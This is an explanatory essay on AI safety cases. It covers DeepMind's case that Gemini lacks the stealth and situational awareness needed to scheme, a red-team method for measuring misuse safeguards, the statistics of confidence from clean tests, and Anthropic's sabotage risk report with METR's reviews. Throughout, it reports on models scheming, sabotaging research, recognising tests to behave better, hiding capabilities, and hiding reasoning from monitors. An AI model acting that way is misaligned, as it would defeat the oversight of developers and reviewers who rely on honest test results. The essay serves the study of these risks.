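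- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

At each company, a single bad change got through the ordinary controls, without anyone needing exceptional stealth, and reached a system where it could do great damage.

Knight Capital is the weaker example, because its loss was less than half of the $1 billion in the reviewers' own definition. Both events still count against the premise, even though they were accidents and DeepMind's argument concerns a model that causes harm on purpose and hides it. If an employee can cause a CrowdStrike-sized outage by mistake, a saboteur could perhaps make the same change and pass it off as a mistake. DeepMind could more plausibly object that accidents are poor evidence about harms that need many hidden steps over months, such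 as gradually taking control of a company.

The reviewers also described ways harm could occur without scheming. In one scenario, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access. The agent proposes a change with a plausible summary, a colleague approves it, and the new settings later bring down cloud services used by hospitals and airlines. DeepMind's text mostly limits the argument to scheming, which would exclude this scenario. But its top claim is not limited to scheming, and the reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately chosen the broad wording because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

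Another objection concerns the word "both" in the first premise. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might do harm if its users supplied the information it needed. A model with awareness but little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or act openly with their support. If either ability can be enough, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both, and can no longer rely on one set of tests if the other is wrong. The reviewers recommended rewriting the argument to require that the model lack both abilities.

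The reviewers also thought the evaluations provided less evidence than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one pattern, in which the model had to realise that it needed to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They found that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others, including the test of influencing decisions, gave weak evidence against it. A model might also fail an awareness test because it is bad at using tools, or because it understood its situation and chose not to act.

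Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show these abilities in DeepMind's tests, and weak support for the claim that it lacks them in real use. They made these judgements qualitatively because they thought the probabilities needed to calculate how strongly each result favoured DeepMind's claim would be too subjective.

Even if the case were sound, it would not hold for long. Situational awareness makes an AI agent more useful, as do planning and creativity, which also help with stealth. The developer is therefore working to create some of the abilities that the case depends on the model lacking. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what observed behaviour would end the case, in addition to the four-month period. Since April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has included a level for tracking stealth and situational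 awareness.

Some of the criticism depends on the reviewers' chosen standard. They assessed the case as if it supported a deployment decision, and set out to show that the system was not safe. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop Assurance 2.0, and several complaints are about departures from its notation. A researcher who only wanted to publish a new set of evaluations could reasonably ignore those complaints. The reviewers also praised DeepMind's clear argument and its decision to publish the evaluations, and thought the gaps were typical of the field. The missing definition of severe harm and the CrowdStrike example are harder to dismiss, because they matter under any notation.

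### A case for safeguards against misuse

An inability argument doesn't work for a model that can already help attackers. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) start with such a model and ask whether its safeguards keep the added harm below a limit. They consider attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count an effort as an attempt only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.

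The imaginary developer has trained its model to refuse harmful requests. It checks users' identities, runs automatic filters on requests and answers, bans suspicious accounts, and pays people who report weaknesses. It updates the model and the filters every 24 hours to fix the weaknesses it finds.

The developer measures these safeguards by how much time they cost an attacker. A novice who spends weeks looking for a way past them has less time for the rest of the plan, and may give up. The measurement goes as follows:

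1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team tries to get useful answers from the protected model. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.
3. For each red-team member, the developer plots the time spent against the number of requests fulfilled.
4. The developer adds time for safeguards that it tested separately. For example, it does not actually ban red-team members from the main test, which would waste their time. A different team estimates how long a banned attacker would need to get a new account.
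5. The developer combines the curves and extends them to longer attempts.

The red team should be at least as capable as the novices, or the test will make the safeguards look better than they are. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring outside specialists who own no shares in the company and earn more when they get past the safeguards.

The results go into a model of expected harm per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

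Here a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the average harm from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds, which the developer compares with the limit, T. (In the printed formula for the world without the assistant, p(t) is the curve for the unprotected assistant. This looks like a misprint, because it doesn't match the definitions.)

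The term p(t) accounts for red-team effort. Suppose the safeguards add two months of effort for every month of work with the unprotected model. A three-month attempt against the protected model then has the same chance of success as a one-month attempt with the unprotected one.

Clymer and colleagues give no values for a, D and T in the text, so the values here are invented. Suppose there are ten attempts per year, a successful attempt kills 100 people on average, and the limit is one added death per year.

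| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts per year | Chance of success without the assistant | With the unprotected assistant | With the protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 1 | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |

The last column comes from the unprotected assistant's success curve at a third of the time: about ten days, one month and four months. Multiplying the attempts by their chances of success, adding the rows and multiplying by 100 deaths gives these results:

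- Without the assistant: 1.3 expected deaths per year.
- With the unprotected assistant: 9.2 expected deaths per year, or 7.9 more than without it.
- With the protected assistant: 2.1 expected deaths per year, or 0.8 more than without it.

The protected assistant passes because the 0.8 deaths it would add are below the limit of 1. If there were 20 attempts per year, it would add 1.6 deaths and fail, even though the red team's results would be the same. In both cases, the safeguards remove about 90% of the harm that the unprotected assistant would add.

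The same formula can include measures outside the model. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions hardening critical infrastructure as another way to reduce the risk. If such work halved the average harm from a successful attack, the formula would again give 0.8 added deaths for the assistant, even with 20 attempts.

### After release

The estimate can quickly become wrong once the model is public, because many more people will look for weaknesses and share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep testing after release. If the developer sees the risk rise towards the limit, it must reduce the risk within one month by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

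To check whether one month is fast enough, they simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. The risk passed the limit three months after the failure, because a novice still needed time to carry out the attack. They conclude that a one-month response is sufficient. But that month starts only when the developer notices the risk rising, so the developer has about two months after the failure to notice.

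The simulation also assumes that the failure doesn't change the number of attempts. That seems optimistic, since news of a way past the safeguards might encourage more people to try. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some assumptions in their main model are false, but think a developer could make each one conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. For instance, they let the red team tackle the requests in any order, although a real attacker would need the answers in a particular sequence.

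Too many conservative choices can make the estimate useless, because models that are safe enough would appear too risky. Clymer and colleagues describe their method as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and advise caution where a decision depends on its details.

The method also suits slow attacks much better than fast ones. If an attacker could cause large-scale harm within a few days of getting past the safeguards, a response that takes a month would come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. They also expect difficulty with harms that need only a few requests, because the safeguards must then make it very hard to get an answer to each one.

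### What both cases depend on

Each case works only if its threat model is complete. DeepMind's case fails if a model can cause severe harm without exceptional stealth. The misuse case includes the claim that the assistant can push the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular route. The evidence is experts' assessment of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. If the assistant also gave substantial help to experienced attackers, the developer could measure its help to novices perfectly and still underestimate the harm.

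When there are too many routes to test, Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing a harmful task that is especially easy or close to legitimate work. If users cannot get help with that task, they probably cannot get help with harder ones. This would reduce the number of tests, but the developer would still have to show that the chosen task is easier than the routes it stands for.

Both cases also need a limit that cannot be derived from their evidence. Shah and colleagues do not specify the threshold for severe harm, which they consider a matter for society to decide. The external reviewers replied that DeepMind has to state what scale of harm its case covers until society agrees on a threshold. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set no explicit criteria for accepting misalignment risk.

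Clymer and colleagues propose turning the verbal risk levels in a developer's policy into numbers. They aim to make the protected model about as risky as a less capable model without safeguards. This gives the developer a number, but its reliability depends on the baseline. In the worked example, the protected assistant passes if the limit is one added death per year and fails if it is half a death, and more red-teaming would not settle which limit is right.

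## How much confidence can such an argument support?

A test with no failures supports less confidence than it seems to. If a model complied with 1 in 500 harmful requests, a developer who tried 1,000 would still see no failures about one time in seven.

### What a clean test shows

If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for samples of more than 30. To claim with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 in total.

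The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, a test of this length would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, which also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that receives a million harmful requests will comply with about 100 of them.

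According to the medical guide, researchers should also ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. If an automated grader detects only half of a model's harmful answers, the upper bound doubles to 6/n.

Repeating the same prompts also adds little evidence. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested each prompt three times on each model. About 82% of prompt-model pairs had no failures, while a few prompts, some of which failed every time, caused most of the failures. A developer who runs 10,000 prompts three times each therefore has much less evidence than one who runs 30,000 different prompts.

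Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change our beliefs. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and you think the two rates are equally likely. After 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the size of one public benchmark, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%. Kaur compares eight test suites with this standard and finds them adequate for common harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

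Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with fewer trials. In Kaur's illustration, a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure by this team is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the lower pair of rates. But if the team succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, a failure provides no evidence about whether a model is safe. To measure how well a red team separates safe from unsafe models, the developer needs models it already knows to be unsafe, and it probably has none for the worst harms.

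Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a partial way round the shortage of trials. A model that refuses a request may still have a small chance of answering it on another attempt. They measured this chance for each request, and found that the highest value in a set of requests tends to rise predictably as the set grows. The invented numbers below follow their pattern:

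| Number of requests | Chance of a dangerous answer to the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of the chance moves a third of the way to zero. A developer who had tried each of 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answer, but could predict that one request in 100,000 would produce one fairly often.

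Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the risk from 90,000 such requests. Of their forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful as a warning, but a tenfold error is large when a developer is close to its risk limit. The method also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones the model will meet in use, and that attackers do not adapt.

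### When users and models react

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are representative, and attackers can make that assumption false. Suppose a developer collects 30,000 harmful requests from last month's users, and the model refuses them all. A week after release, somebody finds a wording that gets past the model nearly every time and posts it online. The old result still holds for last month's requests, but not for the ones people are sending now.

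Ordinary customers can cause the same problem by using a model in new ways. For example, a developer may have tested a model as a chatbot before a customer connects it to a system that pays invoices. The developer can't use the chatbot tests to estimate how often the model will fail when handling payments, no matter how many of those tests it passed.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In Google DeepMind's simulated sabotage scenarios, Gemini models sometimes recognised the test and usually behaved more safely when they did. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials then show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in that case rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no bound on that rate.

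Running more tests of the same kind may not solve this. Kaur points out that a model that detects it is being tested might follow a single policy across all the tests, such as hiding its capabilities. Thousands of results could then provide little more information than a few.

It helps to ask what a dangerous model would have done in the same test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend this for all evidence in a safety case. One measure they describe compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true (a) with its probability if the claim is false (b):

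weight = (a − b) / (a + b)

The weight is near 1 for strong evidence and near 0 for weak evidence. Suppose a model fails a hacking test, and the developer claims that it cannot hack. A model that cannot hack would fail 99% of the time. If a capable model would try its best and fail only 10% of the time, the weight is 0.82. If a capable model would instead hide its ability and fail 90% of the time, the same test result has a weight of 0.05.

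### Doubt about the argument itself

Even good evidence can sit inside a bad argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when experts calculate the risk of a catastrophe, they really give the risk on the assumption that their argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

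Suppose the estimated risk of catastrophe in a safety case is one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 10% chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. The total risk is therefore at least 1 in 200, and it would still be at least that high if the estimate were one in a billion.

Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year. With the same 10%, meeting that limit would require the chance of a flaw to be below one in a million. Few arguments are that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction.

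Their main example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. Before it opened, some people feared that it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere.

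After the collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed a flaw in the analysis, which had relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. People could only observe a planet that had survived, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. After correcting the flaw, the researchers put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

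A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the 10% in the example (the chance that the conclusion is false if the argument is flawed) matters as much as the 5% (the chance that the argument is flawed). For AI, 5% does not look pessimistic, given that external reviewers found counter-examples to a main premise of Google DeepMind's case against scheming. The 10% is much harder to defend. It might be close to zero for a weak model, which would be harmless even if its developer had argued badly. But a developer needs a reason for using a low figure, and that reason may also be flawed.

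One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. That reply helps AI developers less, because several of them have described ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Putting a number on the confidence

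A safety case can contain both a probability that the system causes harm and a probability that the case's claim about that harm is correct. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times in 20. The 95% measures how far to trust the forecaster, not how likely sunshine is. A developer can often gain confidence by claiming less. For example, it is easier to be sure that a model has less than a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage than that it poses no cyber risk.

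They tried to calculate confidence for a small part of a case about cyberattacks, based on a template from AISI. The claim was that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It had seven components, and all of them had to be true. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply:

- With 90% confidence in each component, confidence in the claim is 0.9⁷, or 48%.
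- To reach 95% for the claim, the developer needs about 99.3% for each component.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts. Seven doubts of 10% make 70%, so confidence in the claim is at least 30%. This holds however the components are related. (The paper describes the sum as exact when the doubts are independent, but it is exact only if no two of them can be true together.)

A full case would have many more components, and Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3% to be extremely hard to reach for a single one. A developer who makes a hidden assumption explicit also adds another component, which lowers the score even though the case is more careful. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using such numbers only to compare versions of an argument or to decide which doubt to work on first.

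It is also unclear where the numbers for the components should come from. Barrett and colleagues used language models in place of a panel of experts to estimate how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold up. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, and each changed little when the team repeated the process ten times. The method is therefore reproducible, but all ten runs could share the same error. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

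Another approach is to count doubts about the argument, known as defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that shows how many of the defeaters found have been resolved, such as 8 out of 10. The score is easy to calculate, but it counts a trivial doubt as much as a fatal one, and a team can keep it high by not looking hard for doubts.

Assurance 2.0 requires that no credible doubt remain that would change the conclusion, a standard that does not depend on a score. Bloomfield and Rushby let developers leave some doubts unresolved, provided that they have examined each one and consciously accepted it. But by their own account, a case no longer meets the standard if there may be doubts that its writers don't know about. Read strictly, that would rule out almost any case for a frontier model today. If the standard instead requires only a thorough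 search for doubts, people can disagree about whether the search was thorough enough.

In their later work on understanding, Barrett and colleagues extend the search to simplifications. Every safety case assumes some things that are not quite true, such as that a coding agent's reviewers are always attentive. The case's writers have to list these assumptions and explain why each is "true enough" for the decision at hand. That assumption might be true enough for an agent that drafts internal reports, but not for one that writes code for industrial robots.

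### Several arguments instead of one

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt considerably. Ord and colleagues cite a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The study first gave reasons to expect that any such black hole would quickly decay. If it did not decay, it would probably keep an electric charge, and natural collisions would already have produced dangerous black holes of this kind that stopped inside the Earth. If that argument was wrong too, the long lives of certain dense stars showed that a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth would naturally last.

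Suppose an AI developer has two arguments that its system is safe, each with a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, there is a 0.25% chance that both arguments are flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% when every argument the developer relies on is flawed, using both arguments instead of one reduces the risk from flawed arguments from 0.5% to 0.025%.

If 1 percentage point of each 5% comes from a flaw that the arguments share, both fail about 1.2% of the time, and the risk is 0.12%, nearly five times as high as with independent flaws. Shared flaws are easy to imagine for AI. A developer might argue both that its model cannot hack and that its monitor would catch the model if it tried. If the model can recognise tests and hide its abilities, it may have misled the developer on both points. If one team listed the threats for both arguments, any threat it overlooked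 is missing from both.

When every part of a single argument has to be true, confidence in the whole is higher if the parts tend to be true or false together. For example, if the same team and budget are responsible for detecting attacks and for shutting the model down, a developer who knows that the team is excellent should be more confident that both will work than multiplying the separate probabilities of success would suggest.

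### Why the most demanding cases may be out of reach

Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies will be able to make strong safety cases for very powerful systems in time. Around the start of 2025, one of them set out the argument in detail for a system that is built within four years and outperforms top human experts at virtually all remote work. The company building it would have to show that the system had less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, over its whole lifetime. The researcher put the chance that companies would manage this at under 20%.

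Security is part of the difficulty, because a company cannot rely on its safeguards if somebody steals the model and runs it without them. The researcher thinks a case this strong would require protection against the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states, and that no company is likely to achieve this within four years, particularly without crippling its productivity.

The other main difficulty is scheming. The researcher thinks it fairly likely that such a system would scheme, and that current methods could not rule it out. The researcher sees about a 15% chance that all the evidence would be favourable, and even then the probability of scheming might fall only to about 3%. To reduce it to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence favouring safety by 13 to 1.

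A probability of 3% means odds of 3 to 97, and 0.25% means odds of 0.25 to 99.75. The first odds are about 12.3 times the second, so 13 to 1 is slightly too high, but the difference is too small to matter.

A more important problem with the comparison is that the 3% is the chance of scheming, while the 0.25% is a limit on the chance of catastrophe. If a scheming model would cause a catastrophe only half the time, the starting risk is 1.5% and a sixfold reduction is enough. But the 0.25% also has to cover stolen models, people inside the company who try to seize power, and every other dangerous system the company builds, so scheming by one model could use only part of it.

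Apart from this arithmetic, the numbers are the researcher's judgements, including the 15%, the 3% and a 40% chance that measures to control a scheming model could not reduce the risk tenfold without placing too great a burden on the company. The 0.25% limit is an ethical judgement, and the researcher has some sympathy for a limit of 1%. Someone who initially thought scheming unlikely would reach a different answer from the same evidence.

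The argument does not depend entirely on the exact figures, however. You could believe there is an 80% chance that scheming won't be a problem and still be unable to show that it won't be, because a company whose model is honest may see much the same test results as one whose model is good at pretending.

AI systems might speed up the safety work. The researcher imagines one year in which they triple its pace and another in which they increase it tenfold. After allowing for delays, this adds about six years' worth of research. But about five of those years come from the systems that provide the tenfold speedup, and the company would first need a safety case showing that those systems would not sabotage the work.

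### What a more modest case can do

One response is to make the safety case for a more limited deployment. Suppose a company releases a model to 300 vetted users instead of to everybody. The chance that its argument is flawed may still be 5%, but the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed might be 0.1% instead of 10%. The risk from a flawed argument then falls from 0.5% to 0.005%, without the company having to reason any better. However, the restriction has to hold, so the case depends on nobody stealing the model.

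Shortening the period a safety case covers reduces the risk under each case, but the risk still accumulates as the case is renewed. If a danger is equally likely to occur in any month, a three-month case covers a quarter of a year's risk, but a company that runs the model under 40 consecutive cases takes on ten years' risk. If every case relies on the same mistaken premise, renewal does nothing to reduce the risk from that mistake. A short period is most useful when the company learns something before renewal that could change its decision.

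A higher limit is much easier to meet. With a limit of 1%, the odds would have to fall only about threefold from a 3% chance. The sceptical researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that control measures could not achieve even a fourfold reduction, and a 40% chance that they could not achieve a tenfold one. With a limit of 5%, the risk from scheming would need no further reduction, at least in the favourable 15% of cases. But the researcher thinks a 5% limit would probably still require security against the most capable states. Raising the limit also changes only what the company calls acceptable and leaves the model as dangerous as before.

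Safety cases for less capable models are more promising, because even if the argument is wrong, the model cannot do much harm. But such cases do not help with the models that people worry about most, and they do not show whether a company would hold those models back until it had a better argument.

### Do companies claim more confidence than they have?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer say they think AI companies' safety frameworks already imply more confidence than is reasonable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about catastrophic risks from AI, published the essay in a series, but the three were not writing on its behalf. They examined policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all from March 2025 or earlier. They found that none stated how much residual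 risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities.

Collman and colleagues direct their most specific complaint at Anthropic. The company promised in its policy to make a compelling case that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk, but the same policy left out highly persuasive models because the company did not yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding of a risk is not evidence that the risk is small. They also object to policies that treat a model's test performance as the most it can do, because users may get more out of it later.

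One proposal is for companies to publish estimates for every source of risk, including sources not yet identified, even if the estimates are guesses. The interviewed practitioners' distrust of numbers is a reason for caution. A guess about unknown dangers can look like a measurement in an official document, and a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to guess low.

A company that compares only its calculated risk with a limit, leaving out the chance that its argument is wrong, is in effect assuming that chance is zero. It could estimate a range for it instead. If the chance of a serious flaw is between 1% and 20%, and the chance of catastrophe if there is one is 10%, flaws add between 0.1 and 2 percentage points to the risk. With a limit of 0.25%, the company could not tell whether it had met the limit, but it would know that a second, independent argument would probably help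 more than another 30,000 tests.

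## Does arguing for safety bias the people who write the argument?

People who have to argue that a system is safe know their conclusion before they start. Even if they are honest, confirmation bias may lead them to look harder for evidence that supports it and find reasons to dismiss evidence that doesn't.

Suppose a developer runs 100 simulated sabotage tests and the model misbehaves in 10. Half of the tests have a fault, such as a broken tool or an unrealistic prompt. The author of the safety case examines the 10 bad results, finds faults in five, and discards them, but nobody examines the 90 good results. The measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 10% to about 5% (5 out of 95), although the author was right to discard each of the five. If someone had checked every test, they would also have discarded about 45 good results, and the rate would have stayed at 10%.

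A commercial interest makes this worse, because a company that wants to release a model has more reason to recheck bad results than good ones.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known example is the loss of the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2009) investigated the loss for the British government in *The Nimrod Review*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

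Haddon-Cave later summarised the findings in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage the crew could not reach. The design had allowed fuel to touch pipes at 400 degrees since the 1960s, and people had become used to leaks. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in that part of the fuselage, and it left 40% of the risks unresolved or badly mitigated, including the fatal one. The crews and engineers who operated the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed.

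Confirmation bias was one of several causes. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's finding that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems also deliberately hid from its customer how many hazards it had left open. Changing the format of a document would not prevent that kind of dishonesty.

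Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general had become "self-fulfilling prophesies", because their writers argued that equipment was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. He saw the same danger in Goal Structuring Notation, where the writer starts by putting the desired conclusion at the top of the diagram. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and defining them as reasonable confirmation that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). He also wanted them to be short and written in-house with the people who operate the equipment.

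However, Haddon-Cave did not want to abolish safety cases, and in 2017 he still called them "invaluable". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites his review to support them, quoting his conclusion that a Nimrod safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. Both uses of the review seem fair. A competent author could have found the fatal hazard, but people who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to look for it.

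### Evidence beyond Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticises safety cases more generally, arguing that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find support for that view. She says they should look for ways it could be unsafe instead. Her testimony to the US Senate, in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate safety arguments but spend little time making the system safer.

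In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson accepts that Leveson's paper contains useful reminders of the limits of safety cases, but says it does not show that safety cases don't work. He thinks she gives too much weight to Nimrod, and that published data, for example from the North Sea, do not support one of her claims about offshore oil and gas.

There is little evidence to settle the debate. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have measured whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli and colleagues ask what research methods could supply the missing evidence. To test for confirmation bias, researchers could give two groups the same file with several hazards hidden in it. One group would argue that the system is safe, the other would report its risks, and the researchers would count the hazards each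 group found. Reproducing the pressure of a real release date would be harder.

Accident inquiries are weak evidence of this bias, because nobody examines the safety cases of aircraft that haven't crashed in the same detail. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard complaints much like those about Nimrod, including that companies wrote safety cases mainly to comply with the rules. This suggests the problem isn't limited to the armed forces, but this inquiry also followed an accident. If equally poor safety cases are common among systems that never fail, we can learn less from the inquiries about how much harm the bias does.

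### Publishing the risks instead

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposes risk reports as an alternative in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. A risk report would collect the evidence for and against a company's AI systems being dangerous, without having to conclude that they are safe or estimate the overall level of risk. It would cover security incidents, misaligned behaviour, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out.

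Greenblatt thinks writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, because they would be trying to argue that a model is safe. He expects the effect to be worse if the company would release the model anyway, since the safety case would then serve mainly to make the company look good. Experts also disagree widely about the dangers of powerful AI, so he thinks it is more useful to give them the evidence than one company's argument.

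Greenblatt himself raises a serious objection to risk reports, which is that they may weaken the developer's burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, a safety case fails because nobody has shown that the system is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop. A developer writing a risk report from the same evidence may state that nobody has found compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue. The developer also controls much of the evidence and may choose not to look for more.

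Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers. But he expects them to write bad safety cases in practice, and he expects that pointing this out would not be enough to make anyone stop them. He wants developers to say clearly when they can no longer make a good argument for safety. They might even include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it.

A commenter on the Redwood Research blog doubts that the name matters much, because authors who would leave extreme dangers out of a safety case would probably leave them out of a risk report too. Greenblatt concedes that companies could still press authors to play down their concerns. But his proposal would also have outside experts with no financial ties to the company review the report, comment publicly on anything the company had removed, and say whether they had seen enough information. Ideally, outsiders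 would write the report as well.

### Anthropic's pilot report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assess the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models, mainly Claude Opus 4. They explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that they had met a limit set in advance. They still concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

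They considered nine ways in which sabotage could lead to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or sabotaging safety research. Three general claims supported the conclusion:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
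- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, began reviewing a draft in August. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the argument, mainly those behind the second and third claims. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to hide a bad motive, or to recognise a test, without putting the thought into words, so Anthropic's monitoring of written reasoning could miss it. METR thought this unlikely for a model as limited as Opus 4. It also found that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for the model to sabotage safety research or poison training data.

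The review changed some of the report's factual claims as well as its reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. METR found 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft, and 3 significant and 9 minor issues in the final one, some of which were new.

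METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to METR's questions, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. Anthropic could review METR's text before publication to protect confidential information, but made no changes.

Bowman and colleagues write that, besides producing a risk estimate, the drafting and the reviews led Anthropic to adopt a mitigation, changing its training so that models' reasoning would be easier to monitor.

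### The reviews in 2026

METR's later reviews were more critical. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it thought several supporting claims were weak. It had noticed some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment missed, and suspected there might be more. The model might also have behaved better in the assessment because it recognised the tests.

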